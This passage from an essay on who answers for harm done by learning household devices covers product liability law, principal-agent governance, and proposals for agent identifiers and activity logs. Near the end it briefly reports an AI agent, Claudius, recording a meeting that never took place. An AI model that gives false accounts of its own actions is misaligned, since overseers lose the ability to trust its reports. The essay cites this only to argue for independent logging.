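The first premise is plausible for a single act. We don't blame a driver for hitting a child who ran out from behind a van if no driver could have stopped. But people can be responsible for creating a risk they knew they couldn't fully control. Someone who lets an excitable dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though she couldn't predict which one. A company that sells a learning dryer knows the dryer will encounter laundry nobody tested. If the company puts no limit on the cycle, it is responsible for that decision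 and at least partly for what follows.

The second premise is true of the exact cycle length but not of every feature that matters. An engineer who can't predict what the program will learn can still fit a switch that cuts the power at a fixed temperature. A program that learns how much detergent to buy could need the owner's approval to order more than six bottles. The less a maker can predict a program's choices, the more reason it has to limit them from outside. A maker that omits a cheap limit can't fairly use the program's unpredictability as an excuse. This reply is weaker for a program that talks to people or drives a car, because it is much harder to state in advance which of its actions are dangerous.

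The third premise seems right for today's household devices. Rejecting it wouldn't help much, because even if a court held the dryer responsible, someone would still have to pay for the damage to the kitchen.

The main legal answer is that compensation doesn't require the kind of control described in the first premise. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court assessing a product's safety must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The owner of the learning dryer would therefore probably have a claim even if every engineer had been careful.

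A defender of Matthias could reply that a company can owe compensation without being to blame. If the company had tested the dryer thoroughly and fitted a sensible limit, and the dryer still caused a fire, the company would have to pay for the damage to the owner's kitchen, but it would be odd to call its engineers culpable. John Danaher, in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), points out that people may keep looking for somebody to punish after a robot causes harm, and find nobody who deserves it.

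In that situation, I think the fire was an accident. People already accept this when a well-made boiler fails for a reason no engineer could have foreseen. Learning machines may make such accidents more common, which is a reason for companies to be cautious about where they use them. Makers and deployers are still answerable, because they chose to put the machine into someone's home and can explain, repair and pay for what it does.

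### Accountable principals and governed agents

Some designers of digital systems build this conclusion into their definitions. Knowles, Page and Mitwicki (2023), in *Distributed Governance a Principal-Agent approach to data governance*, divide a network into "autonomous principals", which can make free choices, and everything else. The principals are individuals, organisations and political entities such as countries. They are accountable for what they choose, while devices merely follow algorithms. A network therefore has to authenticate a device, but it needs more information about a person, including which communities' rules apply to them. On this view, the washer-dryer never makes a free choice, and some principal is always accountable for what it does.

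*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical vaccination programme in which software agents act for patients and medical staff. One patient, John, cares for a vulnerable relative. He is registered with a clinic in one country but wants to be vaccinated near his home in another. A robotic arm takes vaccine from a cold store, and staff must use each thawed batch before it spoils. Eligibility rules change often and may differ between the two countries, and nobody controls all the systems. Kampik and colleagues argue that the agents therefore need norms, policies and preferences in a form their programs can use. A norm might forbid wasting vaccine, a policy might put carers first, and a preference might be John's wish for a clinic near his home.

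The two views conflict over the word "autonomous". Knowles and colleagues reserve it for beings with free will, whereas Kampik and colleagues apply it to programs that pursue goals by themselves. Kampik and colleagues don't treat every device as an agent, because they distinguish agents from "artefacts", the tools that agents use. A cold store could be an artefact, while the program that schedules its deliveries is an agent. Knowles and colleagues observe that current rules assign liability to principals, not algorithms. That is a good reason to identify the principal behind a device, but the device may still work independently of its owner in some matters.

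In practice, a designer needs both norms for the device and somebody who answers for it. If a clinic answers for its scheduling program but the program has no norms, it has no way to choose between John and another patient when the vaccine will spoil in half an hour. If the program has excellent norms but no clinic is accountable for it, John has nobody to complain to when it wrongly turns him away. Norms can also conflict, as when avoiding waste would mean vaccinating somebody who isn't eligible, so a person has to decide in advance which norm takes priority.

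Keeping a principal behind every device also takes some effort. A maker can go bankrupt, a cloud service can close, and an owner can sell a house with its smart lock still linked to her account. EU product law addresses part of this problem by making importers and other companies liable when an injured person can't reach the manufacturer. If no solvent company is left, countries would need compulsory insurance or a compensation fund to cover the harm.

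### Identifiers and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) discusses ways to make it easier to find out what AI agents are doing and who is behind them. Two of its proposals, agent identifiers and activity logs, would also suit household devices, but neither is yet generally required for them.

An identifier is a label that an agent presents when it deals with others. It could identify the program, its version and who answers for it. If the washer-dryer's order had included one, the retailer would have known that a machine had placed it, and could have asked the owner to confirm an order ten times larger than usual. She would also have had a stronger argument that the retailer should have noticed the mistake. A reliable identifier needs technical credentials that another program can't copy. Somebody also has to keep the register of identifiers accurate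 when an owner sells the machine or a maker changes its name. Even a reliable identifier wouldn't prove that the owner wanted the detergent.

Identifiers also make agents easier to block. Amazon complains that the shopping agent Muse doesn't identify itself, but Muse's developer has little reason to change that unless shops offer something in return or a law requires it.

An activity log records what an agent received, what it did and when. For the order, it could show that the detergent tank was nearly full and that the program requested forty bottles anyway, eight minutes after the update. For the fire, it could show the drum's temperature and any warnings the machine displayed. These records would help distinguish a faulty update from a filter the owner hadn't cleaned. They might not show why a learning program chose a particular cycle, and the recorded readings could be wrong if a sensor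 was broken.

The log would have to survive the fire, so the machine would need to store a copy elsewhere. A separate program should write the log, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as when Claudius recorded a meeting that never took place. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use them will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. In a home, such a log could reveal when people sleep, wash and go out. Explaining a dryer fire requires a record of the machine's temperatures and software versions, but not of conversations in the kitchen.
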